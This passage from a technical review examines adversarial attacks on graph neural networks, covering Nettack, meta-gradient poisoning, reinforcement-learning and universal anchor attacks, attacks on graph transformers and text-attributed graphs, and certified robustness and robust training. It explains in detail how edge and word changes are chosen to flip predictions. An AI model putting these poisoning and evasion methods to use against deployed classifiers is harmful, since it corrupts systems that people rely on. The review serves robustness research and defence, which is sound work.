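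The error matters because it varies between candidates and can change their ranking, which is all the attacker needs to get right. The two weaker candidates in the example are the isolated node that scores −1 and the heavily linked node that scores −3. The slopes predict margins of −0.69 for the first and −0.06 for the second, so an attacker who follows the gradient would choose the isolated node. The true margins are 0.44 and 0.41, so the heavily linked node is slightly better. Neither would flip the prediction, although the slopes suggest that both would. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in loss, they found that some gradients even had the wrong sign.

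How well the gradient method worked depended on the graph. On Cora-ML it did almost as well as Nettack, leaving 3% of predictions correct compared with 1%. On PolBlogs it left 41% correct, which made it less effective than adding random links to nodes in the other class. Wu and colleagues tested averaging gradients along the path from 0 to 1. On 100 randomly chosen Cora-ML nodes, their attack left 4% correctly classified with ordinary gradients and none with averaged gradients.

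### One deleted edge, and graphs with a known answer

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, restricted the attacker much more. In their node classification experiments, the GCN's weights stayed fixed, and the attacker could delete only one edge, which had to be within two steps of the target node. So few edges qualified that the researchers could try each one and find the worst possible result.

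On Cora, deleting a random edge lowered the GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 78.5%, and deleting the most damaging edge lowered it to 70.7%. About 87% of the papers that the GCN had classified correctly therefore stayed correct whichever nearby edge was deleted. The most damaging deletion lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points on Citeseer, eight on PubMed, a third citation network, and between three and four on a network of e-commerce transactions with 2.4 million nodes. With two deletions, accuracy fell to 60% or lower, but Dai and colleagues warned that removing two links from papers with so few might also change the correct answer.

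These losses are much smaller than those under Nettack, possibly because Nettack had a larger budget, could add links as well as delete them, and attacked selected targets rather than the whole test set. Deletion is also weaker in principle. In the worked example it had no effect, whereas adding one well-chosen link flipped the prediction.

The gradient method did well in this setting, at 71.3%, close to the worst case. It had only a few existing edges to choose from.

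Dai and colleagues also designed an attack for cases where the attacker can see only the model's predicted labels. Their method, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program picks one end of an edge and then the other, which avoids comparing every pair of nodes at once. After its last change, it receives a reward of +1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review of the field, calls this the first attack on graph data to use reinforcement learning. RL-S2V reduced accuracy on Cora to 71.2%, again close to the worst case. On a second set of papers, where it could not query the model at all, it still reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, so part of what it had learned carried over.

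In a second set of experiments, Dai and colleagues used a task with a definite right answer. They generated 15,000 random graphs, each made of one, two or three separate pieces, and trained a GNN called structure2vec to count the pieces. Because a simple program can count them exactly, they could limit the attacker to changes that left the count the same, so any wrong answer after the attack was the model's mistake.

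On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, a version of structure2vec with five rounds of message passing was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Random changes to the graphs reduced its accuracy to 85.7%, and RL-S2V reduced it to 49.5%. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates its most successful attacks, reduced it to 42.5%, but this method needs to see the model's confidence.

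The same design was much more robust on graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, where it still scored 91.3% under RL-S2V with five rounds of message passing, but only 42.9% with two. A likely reason is that five rounds carry information across most of a small graph, so the model can come closer to actually counting the pieces. On the larger graphs it probably relied on local clues that usually go with the right count, which an attacker could change without changing the count. The experiment is good evidence that GNNs can have adversarial examples in the strict sense, though it used an artificial task and a different model from the GCN.

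### Poisoning a whole graph

Nettack and RL-S2V target one prediction at a time. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) instead tried to reduce a GCN's overall accuracy at classifying nodes by altering the graph before training.

For this purpose the attacker needs to know how each edge affects the model that training will eventually produce. Nettack leaves this effect out. Zügner and Günnemann computed it by following the training procedure step by step. Training starts from weights θ₀ and repeats

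θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A)

where α is the step size. Every step uses the adjacency matrix A, so the final weights θ_T depend on A as well. The attacker differentiates the final loss with respect to A, both directly and through all the steps that led to θ_T. The result is a meta-gradient, a term from research on learning to learn, where people use it to improve the settings of a training procedure. Here the graph takes the place of such a setting, and the aim is to make the outcome worse.

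The attacker trains the linear surrogate on the true labels and uses it to guess the labels of all the other nodes, whose real labels are unknown. The attacker then retrains the surrogate from scratch for 100 steps and computes the meta-gradient of the loss on the guessed labels. Each pair of nodes is scored by its entry in the meta-gradient, with the sign reversed if the pair already has an edge. The attacker picks the pair with the highest score and adds an edge if there is none or removes the existing one, provided the change passes the same degree test as in Nettack and no node loses its last edge. The attacker repeats the process from the retraining step for each further edge.

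With a budget of 5% of the edges, about 400 in Cora-ML, the GCN's error rates were as follows:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| Gradient that ignores training | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Random changes that use the true classes | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Meta-gradient | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

Attacking with a gradient that ignores training had almost no effect, which suggests that the damage comes through the trained weights. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignores links, so using the graph now hurt performance. An attacker who saw only 30% of the nodes in Cora-ML and changed 10% of the edges could still raise the error rate to 21.2%.

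In another test, Zügner and Günnemann changed a quarter of the edges in Cora-ML to separate the attack's effect on training from its effect on prediction. A GCN trained on the clean graph had an accuracy of 0.85 on that graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph reached only 0.52, even when tested on the clean one. They concluded that the attack disrupts training and leaves the model with bad weights.

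This makes the result a poor match for the evasion attack that caused an image classifier to label a panda as a gibbon. An image classifier trained on corrupted photographs would be a closer comparison for the meta-gradient attack. The small drop from 0.85 to 0.83 also does not show that a trained GCN tolerates changes to a quarter of the edges, because the attacker chose these edges to disrupt training, not to fool fixed weights.

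The figures may also understate what poisoning can do, because the search is greedy, like Nettack's. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) introduces Meta-PGD, a variant that can revise its early choices.

### Attacks mostly link dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues examined which edges the attacks on single targets had changed. They measured the similarity of two papers by the Jaccard index, which is the number of words found in both papers divided by the number found in at least one. For nodes in Cora-ML that a GCN had classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8, they compared the similarity of linked papers before and after a gradient attack. The attack greatly increased the number of neighbours with little or no similarity to the target.

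Nettack showed the same pattern. One of its targets, node 200, had three edges. Nettack removed one to a paper whose Jaccard index with the target was 0.113, and added two to papers that shared no words with the target. It could also change words, but changed none. Across all the attacks they tried, Wu and colleagues found that adding edges was more common than removing them, and that connecting the target to nodes with different features and labels was the most powerful change.

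The linear surrogate explains this. A new neighbour lowers the margin most when its own words count heavily towards a wrong class, and such a paper usually has few words in common with the target. *DeepInsight*, a 2021 study of how to detect such attacks, concludes that both Nettack and the meta-gradient attack also tend to link targets to nodes of low degree. The weights in Â² explain this second preference. In the worked example, the isolated node had a weight of 0.34 and the heavily linked one only 0.08.

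The meta-gradient attack also mostly added edges between nodes of different classes. These made up 71.4% of its changes to Cora-ML, and removals of edges within a class made up another 15.3%. But this pattern cannot fully explain the damage. The random attack in the table of error rates made only these two kinds of change, using the true classes, and raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the meta-gradient attack. Zügner and Günnemann compared the inserted edges with ordinary ones in several other ways and found only a slight tendency to join nodes that were far apart and had few links, so it remained unclear why those particular edges did so much damage.

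## Whether the same attacks work on other models

An adversarial image computed on one network often fools other networks. Szegedy and colleagues found this in 2013 for networks with different designs and different training images. An attacker who cannot see the target model can therefore compute the attack on a surrogate. A single fixed pattern can also make a network misclassify most of the images it is added to. If attacks on graphs behave the same way, the cause cannot lie in one model's particular weights, and comparing models that use the graph's links differently may help to find the cause.

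### Nettack against Column Networks and DeepWalk

Nettack always relies on transfer, because it computes its changes on a linear surrogate. Zügner and colleagues trained two further models, Column Networks and DeepWalk, on the graphs it had altered. Column Networks are another kind of graph convolutional network, but DeepWalk uses no graph convolution. It takes many random walks along the links and gives each node a list of numbers, with similar lists for nodes that often occur close together on the walks. A logistic regression then predicts each node's class from its list. DeepWalk ignores words, so Nettack changed only links for that test.

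The table gives the share of targets that each model still classified correctly.

| Attack | Column Networks, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML | Column Networks, Citeseer | DeepWalk, Citeseer | Column Networks, PolBlogs | DeepWalk, PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Nettack on the target itself | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Gradient method on the target itself | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
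| Random new edges to other classes | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Nettack on neighbours only | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

Nettack reduced DeepWalk's score on Cora-ML from 0.82 to 0.02, close to the GCN's 0.01, so graph convolution cannot be the whole cause. Both models infer a node's class largely from nearby nodes, and Nettack changes which nodes are nearby. If citation links are fragile features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, any model that learns from them should share the weakness. Architecture still affects how much damage the attack does. Column Networks kept 17% of their predictions on Cora-ML and 47% on PolBlogs, where the GCN kept only 6%.

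Some of this damage did not depend on the surrogate, since random links to other classes alone lowered DeepWalk's score to 0.46 on Cora-ML. These were also poisoning attacks, whereas transfer between image classifiers usually concerns evasion attacks. In the table, the attack through neighbours seems to have raised DeepWalk's score on PolBlogs from 0.63 to 0.91, which is odd for an attack and casts some doubt on the 0.63.

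In image models, too, replacing convolution with attention does not remove the vulnerability. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison is a transformer, and it still loses accuracy under AutoAttack. That model had a defence, so its result doesn't show how an ordinary vision transformer compares with an ordinary CNN.

An attacker may not need a surrogate trained for the same task. In *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2023) attacked GNNs without knowing the model or its task. Their method, TANDIS, looks for the changes that most distort a node's neighbourhood, and they report that it was up to 50% more effective on average than earlier attacks.

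### Which kinds of GNN hold up best

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, compared eight GNNs from five families:

- Three convolutional models: the GCN; ChebNet, which is the polynomial network of Defferrard and colleagues; and SGC, a GCN without the ReLU.
- One attention model, GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.
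- Two diffusion models, APPNP and AirGNN, which spread information over many steps and keep mixing in each node's own starting values.
- One sampling model, GraphSAGE, which draws a sample of neighbours and combines them with a learned function.
- One isomorphism model, GIN, whose way of combining neighbours is meant to give different results for different neighbourhoods.

Four graphs were poisoned with the meta-gradient attack, Nettack or random changes. Each model was then trained on the poisoned graphs, and the results were averaged over ten runs. The accuracies below are for two of the graphs when the meta-gradient attack could change up to 10% of the edges. The Amazon Photo graph connects products that customers buy together.

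| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Amazon Photo, clean | Amazon Photo, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.5% | 64.6% | 87.0% | 60.9% |
| ChebNet | 59.3% | 52.7% | 49.2% | 33.9% |
| SGC | 72.3% | 60.2% | 91.6% | 69.1% |
| GAT | 75.5% | 64.7% | 91.7% | 70.5% |
| APPNP | 76.2% | 66.0% | 92.1% | 80.2% |
| AirGNN | 76.6% | 67.6% | 87.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 66.2% | 60.3% | 65.1% | 48.8% |
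| GIN | 70.2% | 60.5% | 29.6% | 27.4% |

Wu, Cui and colleagues conclude that diffusion models resist attacks well and that GraphSAGE and GIN are highly vulnerable. But they judge robustness by accuracy after the attack, which also depends on how accurate the model was before it. On Cora, GraphSAGE lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy, less than any other model, and AirGNN lost 8.9, about as much as the GCN. GraphSAGE ended up with lower accuracy mainly because it started lower. The case for diffusion is stronger on Amazon Photo, where APPNP lost 12 points and the GCN lost 26. GIN performed very poorly on that graph even before the attack. APPNP may have lost less accuracy there because spreading information over many steps makes a prediction depend less on any single edge.

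Nettack's results are harder to interpret. With two changes per target on PubMed, the GCN classified 28.3% of targets correctly and SGC 74.6%. Nettack computes its changes on a surrogate with the same form as SGC, so one would expect SGC to suffer at least as much as the GCN. SGC's lack of a ReLU seems unlikely to explain the 46-point gap. GAT was the most accurate model under Nettack on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with 81.6% accuracy on Cora compared with 65.6% for the GCN.

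### Transfer from one GNN to another

Wu, Cui and colleagues also computed the meta-gradient attack on each model and tried it on the others, with a budget of 5% of the edges. They scored each pair by

(accuracy under the transferred attack − accuracy under the target's own attack) / accuracy under the target's own attack

A score of 0 means the transferred attack did as much damage as one computed on the target itself, and a negative score means it did more. Attacks computed on GAT transferred best, while those computed on the other models generally transferred weakly. GCN was the easiest target, and GAT and APPNP were the hardest.

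A score near zero is weak evidence that an attack transferred, because the original attack did little damage at this budget. On Cora it lowered the GCN's accuracy only from 73.5% to 69.7%, so a transferred attack with no effect would score just 0.05.

In a further test with GCNs of two, three and four layers, attacks computed on a shallower network did more damage to a deeper one than the deeper network's own attack did. Shallower networks were damaged less by attacks computed on deeper ones than by their own. Deeper GCNs may be more fragile, as Wu, Cui and colleagues suggest when they advise against deploying overly large models. But a greedy attack may instead choose less damaging edges when it has to work through more layers, which would make the deeper network's own attack a weak baseline.

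Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence of transfer in *GOttack*. They computed attacks on a surrogate GCN and changed one edge per target. After the attack on Cora, the GCN misclassified 42% of targets, GIN 37% and GraphSAGE 59%. After one random change, the rates were 2%, 17% and 19%. Compared with the random change, the attack raised the error rate by about 40 percentage points for the GCN and GraphSAGE and about 20 for GIN. On Citeseer, this increase was largest for GIN, so neither GIN nor GraphSAGE is consistently safer than the GCN.

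### What "universal" means on a graph

*Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Zang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work on images that fooled a network on most pictures in a collection by adding the same computed, barely perceptible pattern to each. The paper's own method, GUA, searches for a few "anchor nodes" that an attacker can use against any target. To attack a node, the attacker flips its link to every anchor, adding the link if it is absent and removing it if it is present.

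GUA represents the choice of anchors as a vector p with one entry per node, all zero at first. It goes through the labelled nodes one by one, and if the current p doesn't change a trained GCN's prediction for a node, it searches for a small addition to p, which can be fractional, that does. It also rescales p so that few entries grow large. After each pass, it rounds the entries to 0 or 1. It stops once the anchors change at least 90% of the GCN's predictions for the labelled nodes, or after a hundred passes.

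The table shows the average share of predictions that the anchors changed. The anchors came from the GCN alone, so the columns for other models measure transfer. Node2vec is another method based on random walks. The last column gives Nettack's success against the GCN when it makes the same number of changes per target but chooses them separately for each target.

| Graph | Average number of anchors | GCN | DeepWalk | node2vec | GAT | Nettack on GCN |
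|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7.9 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| Citeseer | 7.7 | 77.1% | 81.7% | 74.1% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| PolBlogs | 26.6 | 43.1% | 33.2% | 41.6% | 38.9% | 76.9% |

On the citation networks, a fixed set of anchors worked about as well as changes tailored to each target, and it worked on all four models. This parallels the result on images, but the mechanism is simple. The anchors nearly always belong to a single class, and 99.9% of the successful attacks on Cora moved the target into that class. The attack never succeeded on nodes already in that class. Eight new neighbours from one class outweigh the four or so that a Cora paper has on average. Zang and colleagues achieved a 79.6% success rate on Cora by picking only nodes that the GCN assigned to one class with high confidence. On PolBlogs, where a blog has about 27 links, even 27 anchors changed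 fewer than half of the predictions.

GUA is therefore less universal than the attacks on images. A universal image attack adds the same pattern to every photograph, whereas GUA keeps only the list of anchors fixed and changes different edges for each target. The list is also tied to one graph, since the anchors in Cora do not exist in Citeseer. Tripling a paper's links is also hardly comparable to a barely perceptible change in a photograph. A later method, *GUAP* (2023), leaves the existing nodes and edges alone, does not change the predictions for other nodes, and has a higher reported success rate than GUA.

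Alom and colleagues use the word in another sense, for a kind of position in the graph that attacks tend to exploit. They list every connected group of five nodes and count how often each node occupies each of the 73 possible positions. Two of these positions are at the end of a chain, three or four steps from another endpoint. Nodes that mostly occupy these two positions are at the edge of the graph. GOttack chooses the target's new neighbour only from these nodes, which make up about 23% of all nodes.

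Their evidence is that Nettack already tends to choose these peripheral nodes, though it isn't designed to. They make up 24% of the nodes in Cora but 77% of Nettack's first choices, and 9% of the nodes in PolBlogs but 97.5% of first choices. This fits the earlier finding that attacks tend to add neighbours with few links. However, Nettack's first choices showed little or no preference for peripheral nodes on two other graphs. These nodes made up 20% of PubMed and 25% of first choices there, and 3.25% of BlogCatalog, a heterophilous network of bloggers, and 2.5% of first choices.

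### Graph transformers

Graph transformers, a newer kind of model, use attention to pass information between all pairs of nodes, not just those joined by an edge. They still need information about the edges, which they usually get from positional encodings, numbers that describe where a node sits in the graph. One model, for example, uses the length of the shortest path between two nodes. An attacker can change these numbers by changing the edges.

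Foth, Gosch and colleagues designed the first adaptive attacks on graph transformers, all of them evasion attacks (*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, 2024; published in a journal in September 2025). Gradient attacks need a quantity that changes smoothly, but the length of a shortest path is always a whole number of steps. They therefore built a smooth version of each of five transformers that gives the same output as the original on any real graph. They computed the attack on the smooth version, then tested the resulting edges on the original.

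The most realistic test uses graphs of retweets, which a model must classify as fake or real news. The attacker may only add users from other graphs as retweeters, and the result must still be a valid retweet tree. Changing 2% of the edges in this way could halve a model's accuracy. On the graphs about celebrity news, the GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, although one transformer, SAN, was surprisingly robust. On artificial graphs made of six clusters, the ranking was reversed when the attacker could make only a few changes, and the transformers consistently beat GAT and a variant of it. These results suggest that attention to the whole graph doesn't remove the weakness, though it doesn't reliably make it worse either.

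Attacks transferred less well from the GCN to the transformers than between DeepWalk and the GCN. On the celebrity news graphs, attacks computed on a GCN generally did less damage than attacks designed for the transformer itself, and attacks computed on other transformers transferred better than those from the GCN. Foth and colleagues suggest that the transformers resemble each other more than they resemble a GCN. On the cluster graphs, attacks from the GCN transferred well, but the task has an obvious weak point because each cluster contains a single labelled node, and most of the changed edges were attached to those nodes. A transformer that withstands attacks computed on a GCN may therefore still be fragile, and testing this requires an attack designed for that transformer.

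### Graphs with text features

Many recent graph models replace lists of words with text that a language model processes. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) presents BadGraph, an attack on these text-attributed graphs. The attack is "universal" in the sense that one method is designed to work on both GNNs and pre-trained language models, which process links and text very differently. The attacker may have access to a language model only through its public interface, so the method cannot rely on access to gradients.

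BadGraph reduced accuracy by more than 27% with each of the three GNNs used as a component of the attack. The vulnerability therefore persists when nodes carry full text. But this comparison varies the GNN used in the attack, and it does not show whether language-model features make a GNN more or less robust than Cora's word lists do.

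## Perturbing node features while the graph stays fixed

A feature attack changes node features but not edges, which makes it the closest graph counterpart to changing the pixels of an image. If GCNs still fail under such attacks, their vulnerability cannot come only from having edges that an attacker can change.

### How a changed word reaches its target

On Nettack's surrogate model, whose class scores are Â²XW, the effect of changing one word has a simple form. Let v be the target paper, u the paper whose words the attacker edits, i the word, c′ the correct class and c the strongest wrong class. Zügner and colleagues calculate that adding word i to paper u raises the score of c relative to c′ by

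[Â²]_vu (W_ic − W_ic′)

The first factor is the weight of paper u in the target's prediction. The second is how much more the word counts towards the wrong class than towards the correct one. The attacker gains by adding the word if this difference is positive and by deleting it if the difference is negative. Because no entry of Â² is negative, a word that is harmful in one paper is harmful in every paper within two steps of the target, though the size of the effect varies.

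Suppose every paper has three links and no two neighbours of a paper cite each other. The target's own words then have a weight of 0.25, those of each neighbour 0.125, and those of each of the six papers two steps away 0.0625. Adding a word with a difference of 2 between the classes shifts the margin by 0.5 if the attacker adds it to the target, 0.25 if they add it to a neighbour, and 0.125 if they add it to a paper two steps away.

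A neighbour's words can count more than the target's own. If the target has three neighbours with one, eight and eight links, its own words have a weight of about 0.24, while those of the neighbour linked only to the target have a weight of about 0.27. An attacker who controls that neighbouring paper can therefore do slightly more damage per word than one who controls the target.

The gradient gives the exact effect of changing a word because the surrogate is linear in the words, whereas it was misleading for edges. The effects of several changes add up, so Nettack's greedy search finds the best set of word changes for a given wrong class. In a real GCN, the ReLU makes this calculation only approximate.

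### Words compared with links

The Nettack experiments showed that changing one word has less effect than changing one link. In the earlier example of a paper with a single neighbour, one new link lowered the margin by 1.24. A word in the paper or its neighbour has a weight of 0.5, so a word with a difference of 0.5 would lower the margin by only 0.25, and an attacker would need five such words to match the link.

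This comparison counts one word as equal to one link by convention, even though changing them can take different amounts of effort. An author can rewrite a dozen words of an abstract without anyone's help, but may find it harder to obtain a new citation from a particular paper. So even if changing a word has a weaker effect than changing a link, the vulnerability can still be serious, depending on how many words the attacker may change.

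### Proving that no allowed change succeeds

A certificate proves that no change within a stated budget alters a prediction, which no single attack can show. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first certificate for graph networks. It covers binary features, such as whether a word is present, and assumes an evasion attack.

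Zügner and Günnemann define the attacker's budget by counting changes, allowing at most q changed words in any one paper and at most Q in total. Certificates for image networks typically let every input value change by a small amount, often less than 0.1. That kind of limit doesn't suit data that are either 0 or 1, because any limit below 1 forbids every change.

The two limits can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the target with three neighbours from the earlier example has a margin of 1.2, and the three most harmful words have differences of 2, 1.8 and 1.5. With Q = 3 and no limit per paper, the attacker adds all three words to the target and shifts the margin by 0.25 × (2 + 1.8 + 1.5), or about 1.33, which flips the prediction. If each paper is also limited to one change (q = 1), the attacker does best by adding the most harmful word to the target and to two neighbours. This shifts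 the margin by only 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, so the prediction is safe.

This sorting works because the example is linear. In a real GCN, the ReLU makes the exact worst case too hard to compute, so Zügner and Günnemann compute a lower bound on the margin instead. If that bound is above zero for every wrong class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

The method for the ReLU comes from work by Wong and Kolter (2018) on conventional neural networks. It starts by calculating, for each hidden value, the lowest input R and the highest input S that the ReLU could receive under any allowed change. If both are positive, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged, and if both are negative, it outputs zero. Only when R is negative and S positive is there any uncertainty. In that case the method lets the output h take any value that satisfies

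h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ S(z − R)/(S − R)

where z is the input. With R = −1 and S = 3, an input of 1 really gives an output of 1, but the relaxed version allows anything from 1 to 1.5. The imaginary attacker thus has more freedom than a real one, so a prediction that survives the relaxed attack also survives every real attack within the budget.

Two parts of the method are new for graphs. The limits R and S must account for changes in neighbouring papers as well as in the node itself. To make the computation practical, the words must also be treated as fractions between 0 and 1. Zügner and Günnemann prove that this second relaxation does not change the minimum, because some worst-case solution always consists of whole words. The result is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every formula is linear. They do not need to solve it fully, because every linear program has a companion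 problem, its dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the true minimum.

The same calculation suggests which words to change. Zügner and Günnemann make those changes and run the real GCN on the result. If the prediction flips, they have an adversarial example, which proves the node vulnerable. Some nodes remain undecided because their lower limit is not above zero and the suggested changes do not flip the prediction.

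### Shares of nodes proved robust and vulnerable

Zügner and Günnemann tested GCNs with one hidden layer on three citation networks, with labels for 10% of the nodes. They set q to 1% of the vocabulary, which is about 29 words on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. The table shows the results for a total budget of Q = 12.

| Graph | Proved robust, ordinary training | Proved vulnerable, ordinary training | Proved robust, robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary and robust training |
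|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | about a quarter | 91% | 83% and 83% |
| Citeseer | 17% | about two thirds | 76% | 67% and 68% |
| PubMed | 15% | at least 55% | 63% | 86% and 86% |

The PubMed figure for vulnerable nodes follows from the finding that at most 30% of nodes were undecided on any of the graphs. Feature attacks may be weaker than structure attacks, but on Citeseer and PubMed an attacker can alter most of an ordinary GCN's predictions by changing a dozen words and no links.

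Robust training adds a penalty to the GCN's loss whenever the certificate's lower limit on a node's margin is too small. For labelled nodes, the target is a 90% probability for the correct class even in the worst case. For unlabelled nodes, it is only 60% for the class the model currently predicts, because that prediction may be wrong. Including the unlabelled nodes mattered most on Citeseer, where it raised the share of nodes proved robust from 54% to 76%. After robust training, at most 9% of nodes on Cora-ML, 24% on Citeseer and 37% on PubMed can still be vulnerable at this budget.

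The training barely lowered accuracy on unlabelled nodes, unlike the defences of the image classifiers on RobustBench, though on PubMed accuracy on the labelled nodes fell from 99% to 90%. The contrast with images may reflect the budgets more than the models, since there is no way to convert a budget of 12 words into one of 8/255 per pixel. Raising the training budget on Citeseer from 12 words to 48 lowered accuracy on unlabelled nodes from 68% to 66%.

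A robust prediction can still be wrong. After robust training on Cora-ML, 91% of nodes were proved robust, but the model classified only about 85% of all nodes correctly. At least 6% of nodes must therefore have a wrong prediction that no attack within the budget can change.

The certificates also give some evidence on whether pooling protects a node. Nearly all the Cora-ML nodes that withstood 50 or more changes had neighbourhoods in which the GCN assigned at least 80% of the nodes to the same class. Having many neighbours helped less, and nodes of medium degree appeared to be the most robust, although every node had the same total budget. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that this is because each neighbour of a low-degree node has a lot of influence, while a high-degree node offers more places to attack. In a large neighbourhood, an attacker can also add the most harmful word to one paper after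 another instead of moving on to less harmful words.

### Why words are still not pixels

Word features still differ from pixels, because an attacker can only add or remove a word, not change it slightly. The certificate covers an attacker who flips up to 12 entries and leaves thousands unchanged. A closer counterpart for images would be an attack that replaces a few pixels with arbitrary colours.

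The changes are also less certain to go unnoticed. Nettack can add only words that fit with those already in a paper, but the certificate has no such restriction. Its proofs of robustness are stronger as a result, since they also cover implausible words, but its proofs of vulnerability are weaker, because some of the adversarial examples may contain words that a reader would find odd. These results show that GCNs are sensitive to their input values, but they do not measure how a GCN responds to small shifts in continuous features, the nearest equivalent of an attack on pixels.

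### Weight matrices that do not amplify changes

Later work studies average rather than worst-case robustness. In the thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, Abbahaddou (2025) draws on a 2024 paper with Ennadir and colleagues that derives bounds on the expected robustness of GNNs to feature attacks. Abbahaddou links this robustness to whether the network's weight matrices are orthonormal, and proposes GCORN, a version of the GCN that enforces orthonormality during training.

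An orthonormal square matrix can rotate or reflect a vector but cannot change its length, whereas an ordinary weight matrix may stretch vectors in some directions. If each of two layers triples a change in the worst direction, a change of length 0.1 can grow to 0.9. With orthonormal weights, the change cannot exceed 0.1 at the output, because neither the ReLU nor the GCN's degree-weighted sum can lengthen it overall.

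Most of this reasoning would apply equally to an image network, whose weights can amplify changes to pixels, so amplification by learned weights is a plausible source of vulnerability in both GNNs and CNNs. The limit is likely to be most useful for small changes to continuous features, since flipping a single word is already a change of length 1.

### Graph networks that classify images

The most direct comparison would attack a GNN and a CNN that classify the same images, with the same limit on how much each pixel can change. The attack on the GNN would also have to pass through the step that turns the image into a graph. No comparison that meets these conditions has been found among vision GNNs, superpixel classifiers or GNNs for radar images.

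The graph-building step matters because an image GNN may compute its edges from the image itself. *Vision GNN* (2022) introduced a model that treats patches of an image as nodes. Its largest version classifies 83.7% of ImageNet images correctly, and the family matches or beats comparable CNNs, so low accuracy would not prevent a fair comparison. According to *ViGEO* (2024), the model links each patch to the patches most similar to it and builds a new graph at each graph layer. A small change to the pixels can therefore alter the edges as well as the features. An attack that assumed fixed edges would miss some of the damage that pixel changes can cause, and could make the GNN look more robust than it is.

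Superpixel models raise the same issue because they merge similar neighbouring pixels into regions and use the regions as nodes, so changing the pixels may move the regions' borders. *On Preserving Geometrical Invariance for Superpixel Image Classification using Graph Transformer* (2026) tests its model by randomly adding edges to finished graphs, or removing edges or nodes from them. The model lost accuracy more slowly than the others in the comparison, but the changes weren't chosen to cause errors and didn't alter the pixels.

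There is some evidence that pixel attacks work on image GNNs. In *Adversarial attack on GNN-based SAR image classifier*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) used the fast gradient sign method against a GNN that recognises targets in radar images with 99.09% accuracy, and showed that altering the test images could lower that accuracy. The result shows that GNNs share this weakness with CNNs, but not which of the two is more vulnerable.

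*SIFT-Graph* (2025) supplements the output of an existing transformer or CNN with that of a graph of local image features. It reports that, under a gradient attack of strength 0.0056 on CIFAR-10, this addition raised a transformer's accuracy from 4.1% to 41.06%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 97.88% to 96.79%. Because the model is a hybrid, the result is more a test of adding a second source of information than a comparison of GNNs with CNNs. The result would also be hard to interpret if the attack ignored how the pixels determine the graph.

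*Mini-batch graphs for robust image classification* (Mondal, Jain and Siddiqi, 2021) comes closest to a direct test. It compares ResNet-50, a CNN, with a version in which a graph layer replaces the last layer. Each node in the graph is a whole image. The CNN first converts each image in a batch into a list of numbers, its features. The graph layer then links each image to those with the most similar features and combines its features with the average of theirs.

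They attacked both versions on CIFAR-10 with SimBA and Bandits-TD, two methods that repeatedly query the model and use only its output probabilities. Because these methods query the complete model, their results include any effect the altered image has on which neighbours are chosen. The table shows the plain CNN, the graph version that took the most queries on average to attack, and the same graph version with learned attention weights. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

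| Model | SimBA: success rate | SimBA: mean and median queries | Bandits-TD: success rate | Bandits-TD: mean and median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100.00% | 357 and 302 | 87.93% | 564 and 524 |
| With graph layer | 99.68% | 572 and 387 | 87.66% | 788 and 659 |
| With attention graph layer | 99.79% | 392 and 338 | 87.84% | 590 and 580 |

Adding the graph layer raised the mean number of queries by 60% under SimBA and 40% under Bandits-TD, but lowered the success rates by only about 0.3 percentage points. The median number of queries rose less, by about a quarter, because a minority of images that took very many queries raised the means.

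Mondal and colleagues also prove that averaging an image with k neighbours divides the effect of a perturbation on the class scores by k + 1. With the 16 neighbours they used on CIFAR-10, the effect would be 17 times smaller. The high success rates are less surprising given that averaging also shrinks the image's own evidence for the correct class by the same factor, so any protection has to come from the neighbours. The proof assumes that the neighbours stay the same, but an attack that makes the CNN's output resemble that of another class can also give the image neighbours from that class.

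Both versions use a CNN to process the pixels, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a graph to a CNN, not of replacing the CNN with a GNN.

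## What mathematical analysis says about sensitivity

An attack experiment shows how one method affected one model on one graph. A theorem can cover every graph and every change of a given kind, but only under assumptions that may exclude the changes an attacker would make. Some theorems about GNNs adapt an analysis first developed for convolution on images, while others are based on the neighbourhood average, which has no exact counterpart in a CNN.

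### Stability to small deformations

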